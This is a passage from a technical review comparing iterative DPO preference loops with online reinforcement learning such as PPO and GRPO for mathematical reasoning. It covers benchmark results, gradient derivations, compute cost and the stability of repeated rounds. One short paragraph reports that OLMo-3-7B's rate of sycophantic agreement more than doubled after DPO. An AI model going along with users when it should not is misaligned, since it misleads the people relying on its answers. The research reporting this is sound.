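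Wu and colleagues also conclude that the gains from random rewards on MATH-500 came mainly from recalled answers. That conclusion is less secure, because evaluating a long expression is a different task from solving a competition problem, and clipping affects the two differently. By their account, clipping favours tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, and the model assigns lower probability to its steps in long calculations.

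*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) responds to the concern about contamination by noting that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But contamination mainly concerns the test problems, so clean training data doesn't rule it out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, lists clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations for the gains from random rewards, and considers the question open.

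### Base models from other families

Two iterative preference optimisation methods from 2026 were tested on more models, but both start from instruct models. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) treats the Online-DPO-R1 recipe as the industry standard and compares its own method with it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen3 instruct models. It calls these "base models" at one point, although their developers had already trained them heavily with reinforcement learning.

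*Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also added an SFT warm-up on 1,000 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. As a baseline for their own method, the team ran three rounds of DPO with an NLL term on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 83.9% after the warm-up to 91.9%. However, Tu and colleagues had measured 92.4% for the same instruct model without any warm-up. The two teams tested under different conditions, but the warm-up may well have lowered accuracy that the loop then restored. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy fell slightly over the same loop, from 62.5% to 60.6%.

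The best evidence on other base models comes from reinforcement learning. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used OLMo-2-7B, an open model with released copies from many points during pretraining. They trained these copies for 500 steps on computer-generated school word problems, with either correct or random rewards.

A copy from early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, gained less than a point from either correct or random rewards. A copy from near the end, after 3.9 trillion tokens, solved only 2.5% of the problems at first but gained 79.5 points on average from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones. For the final stage of pretraining, the developers switched to a selected mixture of higher-quality and task-focused text. After just 5 billion tokens of this mixture, accuracy started at 13.5% and random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8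 points.

This last effect was inconsistent. Four of the eight runs accounted for nearly all of it, and only three of the twelve copies from the final stage gained more than 10 points on average from random rewards. But it occurred on newly generated problems, so random rewards can sometimes help even when the model hasn't memorised the answers.

The gains from correct rewards matter more for the question of where a loop can start. Without SFT, a base model from outside the Qwen family went from answering almost no problems correctly to answering more than 80% correctly. These were easy problems, but the result shows that a low starting score doesn't rule out learning. The score is also a poor guide to how much a model will learn. Two of the saved copies each solved 3.5% of the problems before training, but their best runs with the same correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%.

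Another experiment by Mao and colleagues is closer to a round of preference training because it used a fixed set of responses. They took one copy of the model from the end of the main pretraining stage and another from 5 billion tokens later, then trained both on identical responses with identical random rewards. The later copy gained more regardless of which copy had written the responses. It gained 4.5 points against the earlier copy's 0.6 in one case, and 13.7 against 2.9 in the other. Pretraining therefore affects how much a model gains from a given set of data, as well as the quality of the data it can generate.

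It is unknown whether DPO would work as well on these models. It did not in the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, but that was a single round on harder problems. A fairer test would run the full loop on late checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, with and without an SFT warm-up. OLMo's training data is public, so researchers could also check whether it contains the test problems.

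## Does it match online reinforcement learning?

The main alternative to a preference loop is online reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own scored attempts. It samples new attempts for almost every update, whereas a preference loop may train for thousands of steps on one set of pairs. In the most closely controlled comparison, on an instruct model, DPO did as well as the online method GRPO once its samples came from a reasonably recent version of the model. On a base model, one team found that DPO did worse than online reinforcement learning, and another found the two about level.

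### How PPO and GRPO work

Reinforcement learning makes a response more or less likely according to its reward. Using the raw reward gives noisy updates, because a right answer to a problem the model nearly always solves counts as much as a rare success on a hard one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead uses the advantage, which is the reward minus the model's expected reward on that problem. If the model solves a problem nine times in ten, a right answer has an advantage of 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the expected reward, but this takes considerable memory and computation.

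PPO also limits how far training can move the policy on one batch of samples. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. For a token with advantage A, PPO maximises

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A)

where clip(ρ) holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose that ε is 0.2 and that the token had a probability of 0.5 when the model sampled it. If the response was right, training gains nothing by raising that probability above 0.6. If the response was wrong, it gains nothing by lowering the probability below 0.4.

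GRPO keeps the clipping but has no critic. It estimates the expected reward from other responses to the same problem, in four steps.

1. The current policy writes K responses to the problem.
2. A verifier gives each response a reward, usually 1 or 0.
3. A program subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This is the advantage, and every token in the response shares it.
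4. A training step increases PPO's clipped expression, averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the K responses, minus a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model.

If four of eight responses to Natalia's problem are right, each right one has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. If only two are right, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, so each response with the rarer outcome is weighted more heavily. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, which DPO would also skip.

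Averaging over tokens introduces what *AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) describes as a length bias. It reinforces short correct responses more per token than long ones, and penalises long wrong responses less per token than short ones. Some versions of GRPO therefore leave out this averaging.

### The pairwise form of GRPO

Suppose that m of the K responses are right and n are wrong. The average reward is m/K, and the standard deviation is √(mn)/K. Each right response then has an advantage of √(n/m), and each wrong one −√(m/n). Leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the averaging over tokens, the gradient of the GRPO objective for this problem works out as

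(√(mn)/K) × (average gradient of right responses − average gradient of wrong responses)

where each gradient is that of the response's log-probability. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, prove this result. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, had already derived a similar form that keeps the clipping, as does *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026).

DPO also uses the winner's gradient minus the loser's, and weights each pair by βσ(−βg). At the start of a round, every gap g is zero, so every pair has weight β/2. Averaging the DPO loss over all the right-wrong pairs for a problem then gives exactly the same update direction as GRPO.

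The two methods still weight problems differently. The next table gives the multiplier on the right-minus-wrong difference for a group of eight when all the gaps are zero. Only the relative sizes within a column matter, since changing the learning rate would rescale the whole column.

| Right responses out of 8 | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | DPO, one random pair, β = 0.1 |
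|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO learns most from groups of attempts split evenly between right and wrong answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* identifies the multiplier on each group's update as the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The variant Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by this standard deviation, which gives even splits more relative weight. DPO with one pair per problem gives them no extra weight, so a problem the model solved once in eight attempts counts as much as one it solved four times.

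The methods also reduce their updates differently. DPO's weights shrink gradually, whereas clipping in GRPO leaves a token's contribution to the update unchanged until its probability reaches the limit, then removes it.

Wu, Ma and colleagues think GRPO works because it compares right and wrong responses. Both kinds come from the same model and the same prompt, so their gradients share much of their random variation, and subtracting one from the other cancels part of it. If the correlation between the two gradients is 0.8, subtracting the ideal multiple of the wrong response's gradient removes 64% of the variance. Under DPO, this similarity can also make preferred responses less likely, which is called likelihood displacement.

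Methods with the same form of gradient can still produce different results. Truong and colleagues argue that DPO keeps the direction of GRPO's gradient with less computation, but plain DPO did worse in their experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve problems over several turns with search and coding tools, using GPT-4o to judge the final answers. DPO on whole attempts scored 61.6% on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require several facts, and 30.0% on AIME 2024. Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for such tasks, scored 69.6% and 40.0%. DPO overtook it only after they added comparisons between individual steps, which raised DPO's scores to 76.0% and 43.3%. Their preference pairs also favoured attempts with fewer steps and tool calls, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

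### GRPO with two samples

If GRPO mainly compares right responses with wrong ones, it may not need a large group to estimate the expected reward. Wu, Ma and colleagues tested this by reducing the group from 16 responses to two. With two, the advantages are 1 and −1 if exactly one response is right, and zero otherwise. The update is then close to DPO on a freshly sampled pair, but with GRPO's clipping instead of DPO's changing weights on pairs.

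They trained two Qwen models and a small DeepSeek model on MATH, then repeated the Qwen runs on part of DAPO-Math, another collection of problems. The table shows accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts at each problem.

| Model and training problems | Before | 2 samples | 16 samples | Hours, 2 samples | Hours, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
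| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 | 17.7 |

The researchers report that two samples kept 98.1% of the performance with 21% of the training time. The 98.1% figure includes what the models could already do before training. Measured from the starting scores, the two-sample runs achieved about 94% of the improvement in accuracy, which is still a good result with an eighth of the responses (150,000 instead of 1.2 million).

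Two samples per problem may be too few for hard problems. If the model solves a problem one time in fifty, two samples include both a right and a wrong response only 4% of the time, compared with 28% for 16 samples. Wu, Ma and colleagues reply that eight groups of two give the model as good a chance of solving the problem as one group of 16, and a better one if the model improves between groups. That argument assumes the total number of responses is the same, which wasn't true of the two-sample runs in the table.

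Results on AIME 2025, the hardest benchmark, were mixed. After two-sample training on MATH, the DeepSeek model solved 46.8% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, well below the 56.4% it solved after 16-sample training. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better with two samples, at 38.9% against 34.2%. In a longer run on MATH, the researchers sampled again whenever both responses in a pair were right or both were wrong. This version outperformed 16-sample training and took less time.

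These experiments support the view that pairs contain most of the information GRPO needs. They are only indirect evidence about DPO, because all the runs used GRPO's loss and sampled continually from the model as it improved.

### The same model trained with DPO and GRPO

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta compared the two losses directly, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took problems from NuminaMath and removed proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems, which left about 261,000. Their verifier accepted equivalent forms of an answer, such as 1/2 for 0.5. For DPO, they randomly paired one correct response with one wrong one. Roughly half the problems in each batch contributed nothing because their responses were all correct or all wrong.

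The DPO runs differed mainly in how often the team copied the latest weights to the model that generated the responses. The team never did this in offline DPO, did it every 100 or every 10 training steps in the two semi-online versions, and did it after every step in online DPO. For GRPO, they tested only copying after every step. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the reported standard error in brackets.

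| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| DPO, never refreshed | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| DPO, every step | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO, every step | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

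Offline DPO improved MATH-500 scores by just over half as much as online DPO did. Refreshing the samples added 3.5 to 5.2 points on MATH-500 and about 3 on NuminaMath. Refreshing them more often made no consistent difference, and GRPO scored close to all three DPO runs that used refreshed samples.

The error estimates come from 50 sets of answers by each trained model, so they include variation from sampling answers but not variation between training runs. Differences of about a point therefore don't establish a ranking. The advantage over offline DPO is much more secure because it appears for both losses and on all three tests.

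A refresh every 100 steps is still far more frequent than in most preference loops, such as Iterative RPO, whose rounds last up to 5,000 steps. Lanchantin and colleagues tested no interval between refreshing every 100 steps and never refreshing, so their results don't show how long a round can last before the samples become too old. They also used only one model, which had already been through SFT, and note that other starting models might behave differently.

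The pattern was similar in chat, where a reward model scored the responses. With one version of GPT-4 as judge, offline DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 27.3% to 53.2%, DPO with refreshed samples raised it to between 78.7% and 83.1%, and GRPO raised it to 75.2%. On Arena-Hard, online DPO led with that judge but GRPO led with GPT-4o as judge, so neither loss has a clear advantage there.

If DPO and GRPO taught the model different things, using both might work better than either alone. Lanchantin and colleagues added the GRPO loss to a version of DPO that uses every right-wrong pair, and saw no substantial difference. Yari and Koto got gains from a similar combination when they trained three instruct models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, using a reward that also covered format and confidence. Adding a DPO-style term to GRPO raised pass@1 by an average of 1.3 to 1.8 points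 across seven benchmarks. But it made almost no difference on GSM8K itself, and some of the largest gains were on AMC, a very small test. The case for combining the losses is therefore still weak.

### How periodic refreshing saves computation

In fully online training, generation and training must alternate. The sampling processors receive the latest weights, generate responses to a batch of problems and pass them on for scoring. The training processors then make one update, and the cycle repeats. Each set of processors is idle for part of the cycle, and one very long response can delay the whole batch.

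When the team refreshes the generating model only every 100 steps, the sampling processors can work through all the problems for the next 100 steps in parallel, without waiting for each update. The team also copies the weights only once per interval. The model still generates the same number of responses, so the saving comes from less waiting and more efficient use of the hardware.

Lanchantin and colleagues expect the saving to be greatest for large models, which take a lot of compute to sample from, but say its size depends on the implementation. They used 32 H200 GPUs for training and eight for sampling. DPO also needs only two responses per problem in memory during the training step, while GRPO needs the whole group.

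GRPO might also work with less frequent refreshes. Lanchantin and colleagues didn't test this because they considered the theory for older samples unclear. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao et al.) has since proposed ways to adapt such methods to older samples, by restraining the updates and controlling which data the model trains on. If these work well, DPO's ability to train with only periodic refreshes will be less of a reason to choose it.

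### Comparisons on a base model

Online-DPO-R1 includes PPO runs that started from the same base model as its DPO runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without SFT. RLHFlow ran both methods on the full set of problems and on MATH problems alone.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.7 | 76.8 | 62.5 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 47.0 |
| PPO | 43.3 | 79.4 | 62.5 | 33.1 | 40.7 | 51.8 |
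| DPO, MATH problems only | 26.7 | 72.2 | 57.5 | 26.8 | 37.2 | 44.1 |
| PPO, MATH problems only | 33.3 | 77.2 | 67.5 | 33.8 | 40.7 | 50.5 |

PPO leads DPO by an average of 4.8 points across all five benchmarks. More than two thirds of that lead comes from AIME, where PPO solved 13 problems and DPO solved 8. On the other four benchmarks, PPO's average lead is only 1.9 points.

The evidence for PPO is stronger in the runs on MATH problems alone. PPO beat DPO on all five benchmarks, by 25 problems on MATH-500 and 19 on Minerva Math, and its average of 50.5 was also higher than that of DPO trained on the full set. These results support RLHFlow's conclusion that PPO remains one of the most effective methods for this kind of task. DPO reached 51.8 after an SFT warm-up, the same as PPO without one, so in this project DPO needed a supervised stage to match PPO.

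It is unclear how much of PPO's advantage comes from its loss. The DPO runs sampled new responses only at the start of each round, and Lanchantin and colleagues found that training on old samples can lower scores by several points. Running DPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with new responses sampled every 100 steps would help separate the effect of the loss from the effect of fresher samples.

Tu and colleagues got a more favourable result for DPO from the same base model. DPO-VP averaged 48.2 on the five benchmarks. Two versions of SimpleRL, an open reinforcement learning project, averaged 46.9 and 48.7, and a GRPO model averaged 43.7. They describe DPO-VP's performance as on a par with reinforcement learning. However, they reported its sixth round, which scored best on these same benchmarks, and SimpleRL's recipes differ from DPO-VP's in more than the loss, so the comparison is less informative than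 a test in which one team changes only the training method.

Small benchmarks also make these averages unreliable. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, AMC 2023 has 40 and MATH-500 has 500, yet each counts for a fifth of the average. Solving one more AIME problem raises the average by 0.67 points, compared with 0.5 for an AMC problem and 0.04 for a MATH-500 problem. The half-point difference between DPO-VP and the better SimpleRL model therefore equals one AMC problem, and two AIME problems would account for DPO-VP's lead over the other SimpleRL model.

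Luck in the choice of problems also affects scores. A model that could solve 35% of all AIME-style problems would typically score between 18% and 52% on a set of 30. DPO's AIME score of 26.7% and PPO's of 43.3% could therefore come from equally good models. Averaging over many attempts, as Wu, Ma and colleagues did, reduces the noise from sampling but not the noise from having so few problems.

### Computing cost

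DPO-VP took about a day on four A800 graphics processors, which is much less compute than most large-scale reinforcement learning uses. Tu and colleagues give the time on a single processor as two days in one place and three in another. Three days fits their timings for each round better, since six rounds of three to three and a half hours on four processors come to 72 to 84 processor-hours, or 3 to 3.5 days on one.

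Preference loops don't always need fewer responses, though. Iterative RPO sampled about 900,000 responses over its four rounds on GSM8K. Wu, Ma and colleagues used close to that many, 1.2 million, for GRPO with 16 samples, but only a sixth as many for GRPO with two. The more dependable savings come from sampling in large batches and training on only some of the responses. DPO also needs no critic, but this is no advantage over GRPO, which doesn't need one either.

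The two-sample result weakens the argument that DPO needs less compute. GRPO took 2.4 hours to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH with two samples, compared with 9.3 hours with 16. A fair comparison of compute would therefore test a preference loop against an efficient version of GRPO, using the same hardware and the same number of responses.

### DPO in released models

Several model reports from 2025 and 2026 describe using both DPO and reinforcement learning, usually for different purposes. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, two open model families from the Allen Institute for AI, went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with a verifier. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes OLMo 3's preference data. In 125,000 of the pairs, Qwen3-32B generated the preferred response and the much smaller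 Qwen3-0.6B generated the rejected one. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 chose between responses from a pool of 23 open models. This DPO stage prepares the model for reinforcement learning, but it uses other models' responses, whereas a preference loop would use the model's own attempts at problems.

DPO can also have lasting side effects. The same study found that OLMo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with the user when it shouldn't) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning.

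*Limite 1B* (2026) also uses DPO early. The developers first trained the model to imitate a teacher model, then ran one pass of DPO on fixed pairs. Later stages alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning, partly because continued reinforcement learning became unstable at their high learning rate.

Mistral came closer to repeated DPO with its Ministral 3 models, which it trained with an online version of the method. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), online DPO was the final stage for the reasoning models, after reinforcement learning, and was meant to improve conversation and instruction following. The team removed the model's reasoning from each response before a reward model scored it, so the preferences applied only to what the user would see.

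None of these models used repeated DPO in place of reinforcement learning. A result from Nvidia may help explain why developers keep the reinforcement learning stage. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that SFT on a strong teacher's solutions was very effective for smaller models, but that surpassing the teacher required large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That comparison is between reinforcement learning and imitation, so it leaves open whether a large enough preference loop could also surpass the teacher.

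## When do repeated rounds stay stable?

A preference loop could replace large-scale reinforcement learning only if it kept improving over many rounds, and the loops tested on reasoning so far are short. Iterative RPO ran for four rounds and DPO-VP for seven, and both had nearly stopped improving by the end. Longer runs are also risky because each model generates the training data for the next, so a small bias in one round can grow in later ones. The model may start producing nearly the same response every time (collapse), switch between kinds of response without settling (oscillation), or learn from bad solutions that the verifier accepted.

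Mathematical theory covers collapse and oscillation, though only in an idealised loop. The evidence on bad solutions comes mostly from experiments with mathematics problems.

### What one round does to the policy

Chen and colleagues study a loop trained with IPO, the relative of DPO with a finite target, because its best policy has an exact formula. They take one prompt with a fixed list of possible responses, and assume a known probability that each response beats each of the others. The responses for comparison come from a sampling distribution, which may be the current model, an older one or a mixture. Let w(i) be the win rate of response i, meaning the probability that it beats a response drawn from that distribution. Training to the optimum then gives

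π(i) = π_ref(i) × exp(b × w(i)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as the best policy for a reward, with the win rate as the reward. The number b sets the size of the update. Chen and colleagues call it β, although it works in the opposite direction to DPO's β.

With a verifier, a right response always beats a wrong one. Two right responses tie, as do two wrong ones, so each wins half the time. If a share p of the samples is right, a right response has a win rate of 1 − p/2 and a wrong one has a win rate of (1 − p)/2. The difference is one half for any p, so a round multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(b/2). In this idealised case, the reference model matters a great deal, but it makes no difference whether the latest model or an older one generates the samples, as long as they include both right and wrong responses.

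### Fixed and moving references

Suppose b is 2 and the model solves a problem 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25. A round multiplies the odds by e (about 2.7), which raises accuracy to 40%. If each new model becomes the reference for the next round, accuracy rises to 65% in the second round and 83% in the third. If the original model remains the reference, the formula gives 40% in every round, even if the model writes new samples each time.

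Chen and colleagues set the reference between the latest model and the original by averaging their log-probabilities, with weight α on the latest. The table shows accuracy for three values of α.

| Reference model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (α = 0) | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Equal mixture (α = 0.5) | 20% | 40% | 53% | 59% | 65% |
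| Latest model (α = 1) | 20% | 40% | 65% | 83% | 100% |

With equal weights (α = 0.5), the loop stops at the point it would reach after two rounds with a fully moving reference (α = 1). More generally, it moves as far in total as it would in 1/(1 − α) such rounds, or ten rounds if α is 0.9. Moving the reference therefore causes both progress and concentration. After ten rounds with α = 1, the model would fail about once in 5,500 attempts, leaving almost no wrong responses to form pairs.

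In this example, all responses that the verifier accepts have the same win rate, including those with bad reasoning, so their relative probabilities don't change. If 20% of responses are correct and another 5% reach the correct answer by bad reasoning, the loop eliminates the other 75%, but one in five accepted responses still has bad reasoning, no matter how many rounds follow.

Real rounds fall far short of the optimum. With b = 10, which corresponds to a τ of 0.1 in the IPO loss, the formula takes accuracy from 20% to 97% in one round. Three rounds of Iterative RPO took Llama-2-70B-Chat from 12.5% to only 20.8% on MATH. A real model uses the same parameters for every problem, trains on a small sample of responses and has to solve new problems at test time. Training seldom gets near the limit that a fixed reference sets, so the reference may not hold back a real loop for some time. In their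 DPO runs, Lanchantin and colleagues sometimes kept the reference fixed and sometimes updated it along with the model that generated the samples.

### Collapse onto one response

Collapse becomes a danger when the preferences also rank correct responses against each other. Suppose a reward model prefers one correct solution to another 55% of the time, and the model initially writes each equally often. With b = 10, a single round raises the favoured solution's share of the two to 62%. The share stays at 62% if the reference is fixed, but exceeds 99% after ten rounds if the reference moves every round.

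Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume the responses can be ranked so that each does at least as well as the next against every opponent, and strictly better against at least one. With a fully moving reference, the policy then converges to the top response alone. Its entropy, which measures how spread out the probability is, eventually falls in every round and approaches zero. Starting from a more varied model only delays this. If the reference keeps some weight on the original model, every response keeps some probability, but the policy can still get arbitrarily close to a single response as the update size b grows or as α approaches 1.

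They also warn that sampling more from the current model speeds up collapse, but their evidence for this is weaker. They prove it for one round in a particular case, where a few good responses compete with one another and all beat a long list of bad ones. Since good responses beat bad ones nearly every time, those comparisons tell us little about which good response is better. Comparing good responses with each other tells us more, and a better model produces more of them to compare.

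The effect of on-policy sampling over many rounds is less clear. Their condition for near-collapse under IPO includes λ, the share of samples that come from the current model, but the corresponding condition for DPO does not. When they varied λ separately in simulations, a larger λ slightly raised the final entropy under both losses. Update size and a moving reference are therefore better supported as causes of collapse than on-policy sampling is.

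### Oscillation when preferences form a cycle

Preferences can also form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose response A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. When A is the most common, most comparisons are against A, so C gains. Once C is common, B gains, and then A again.

For three responses that each beat the next with probability 1/2 + a, Chen and colleagues prove that the loop keeps oscillating around equal probabilities if

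α² + a²b²λ²/3 > 1

With a fully moving reference, α is 1 and the condition holds for any positive a, b and λ, so even small updates on samples from the current model fail to settle. Oscillation starts when b exceeds 6 if α is 0.5, all samples come from the current model, and the chance of winning each match is 75%. Drawing half the samples from a fixed outside source raises that threshold to 12.

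A verifier's labels can't form such a cycle, because correct answers beat incorrect ones and all other pairs tie. Oscillation is mainly a risk when preferences come from a judge or competing criteria. For example, a panel of raters who disagree about brevity and detail might produce a cycle.

### When the loop is certain to settle

Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence for any pattern of preferences. Subtract one half from every win probability and arrange the results in a matrix, whose norm M is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The loop converges to a single policy from any starting point if

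α + bλM/2 < 1

Putting some weight on the original reference, making smaller updates and using more outside samples all help meet this condition, but it is much stricter than necessary. For eight responses, four right and four wrong, M is 2 and the condition becomes α + bλ < 1. With α = 0.5 and only on-policy samples, b would have to be below 0.5, yet the equal-mixture loop in the table settles with b = 2. M also tends to grow with the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model, so the condition can't be used to choose settings for a real training run.

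### What carries over to DPO

DPO has no such formula for its best policy, but Chen and colleagues prove similar results. With a fully moving reference, the policy collapses onto the top response if the responses can be ranked so that each does better than the next, by some margin, against every opponent. With cyclic preferences, the policy starts to oscillate at a quarter of the update size, so the threshold of 6 in the example becomes 1.5. This is because DPO uses the log-odds of winning, which change four times as fast as the probability does near 50%.

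They also prove that the sampling distribution affects what DPO learns unless the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. More data doesn't remove this effect. Two teams with unlimited comparisons from the same raters could still end up with different policies if different models wrote the responses.

The convergence guarantee for DPO requires some samples from outside the current model and assumes that the gaps between responses stay finite at the optimum. With a verifier's labels, the DPO loss has no minimum, so that assumption fails. The guarantee therefore does not cover the most common reasoning loop, in which DPO trains on right-or-wrong pairs.

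### Simulations with human ratings

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues simulated the loop without training a language model. They used Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset, in which model-written responses have separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, they picked one of the five qualities at random and converted the difference in scores into the probability that one response beats the other. They then applied the exact update formula 3,000 times.

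Only 118 prompts produced a cycle, even though choosing a different quality for each pair makes contradictions more likely. Another 4,924 had a consistent ranking, and the researchers left out the rest. Under IPO, a larger update or a reference closer to the latest model produced stronger oscillation on the cyclic prompts and pushed entropy sharply towards zero on the ranked ones. Under DPO, the update size had the clearest effect on both problems, while the reference mattered less.

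The same patterns appeared when the researchers estimated each probability from only five simulated comparisons, but outcomes at the more aggressive settings varied widely between runs. DPO was especially sensitive to the noise in these estimates.

These simulations confirm that the proven effects extend beyond the constructed examples. They are weaker evidence of how soon a reasoning loop would become unstable, because such loops run for a handful of rounds, not thousands, and never reach the exact optimum in any round. A verifier's preferences are also always absolute, unlike any in the simulations.

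### Why hard-won answers are less reliable

A loop with a verifier faces a more immediate problem with false positives, which are accepted responses that are not sound solutions. *Mining or Synthesis?* argues that sampling more responses per problem lets in more of them. Suppose an attempt with incorrect reasoning still reaches the accepted answer 5% of the time. If the model reasons correctly in half of its attempts, about 5% of the accepted responses are false positives, but the share rises to about 49% if it reasons correctly in only one attempt in twenty.

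Taking more samples changes which problems enter the training data, but not these shares for any one problem. In the second case, two attempts would produce an accepted response about 19% of the time, and sixteen attempts about 81% of the time. The paper proves that the more attempts it takes to get the first accepted answer, the more likely that answer is to be a false positive. The proof assumes that the verifier accepts failed attempts at the same rate on every problem. This is a simplification, because some answers are much easier to guess than others.

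The team then checked this with real responses. They had Qwen3-8B write up to eight responses per problem and grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected response. Three people with doctorates in mathematics reviewed 100 accepted responses from each group, without knowing which group each response came from. Two language models reviewed 1,000 from each group.

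| Share judged to be false positives | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The rise from 28% to 49% is unlikely to be due to chance, and all three rows show the same trend. The absolute rates are less certain. Only one person reviewed each response, so we can't tell how often reviewers would agree, and the rate depends on how much missing reasoning a reviewer will accept. Under the model reviewers' instructions, for instance, an unjustified step counted as a failure even if the final answer was correct.

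The verifier accepts some plainly bad responses. One problem defines b as the decimal part of √2 and asks for 1/b, which is exactly √2 + 1. One response from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rounds the value to 2.42, degenerates into strings of unrelated words, and then gives 2.414 as its final answer, which the verifier accepted. In a preference pair, this response would be the winner, and DPO would raise the probability of everything in it.

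### Do more samples also cause larger policy changes?

The second argument in *Mining or Synthesis?* applies even if the verifier never makes a mistake. To raise accuracy on a problem from 50% to 90%, a policy has to move at least 0.37 nats of KL divergence away from the reference. If accuracy starts at 6%, or one success in sixteen attempts, the policy has to move at least 2.2 nats. Hard problems therefore require larger changes, which can make training unstable.

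This is a lower bound on how much it takes to learn a hard problem, so it doesn't show that the change does any harm. The team also measured how far Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct drifted from its reference on MATH-500 problems. The divergence was 0.0031 with two samples per problem and 0.0071 with sixteen. But sixteen samples also produced about three times as many training pairs (16,241 against 5,246), and so proportionally more training steps. The extra steps alone could account for the larger drift.

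Another experiment by the team suggests that the amount of training matters here. When they fixed the data at 5,000 pairs, accuracy was between 21.3% and 21.4% whether they took two, four, eight or sixteen samples. The pairs from larger samples were no worse for training, even though they were expected to have a higher rate of false positives.

### Repairing failures with the answer in view

The paper's method, PACE (Proximal Alignment via Corrective Exploration), takes only two samples per problem. If one is right and the other wrong, they form an ordinary preference pair. If both are right, PACE skips the problem. If both are wrong, it prompts the model with one of the failed attempts and the correct final answer to write a correct step-by-step solution. The repaired solution becomes the winner and a failed attempt the loser.

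PACE therefore uses the answer key to write solutions as well as to check them, much like the rationalisation step in STaR. A model given the answer can generate steps that only appear to lead to it. To catch this, PACE removes the final answer from the repaired solution, has the model derive it again from the remaining steps, and discards the solution if the result is wrong. This check may miss some bad repairs, since the last remaining step could already state the answer.

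The team compared PACE with the Online-DPO-R1 recipe at four sample sizes, starting from three instruct models. They trained for four rounds, with 40,000 problems per round. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.9 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
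| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 57.6 |

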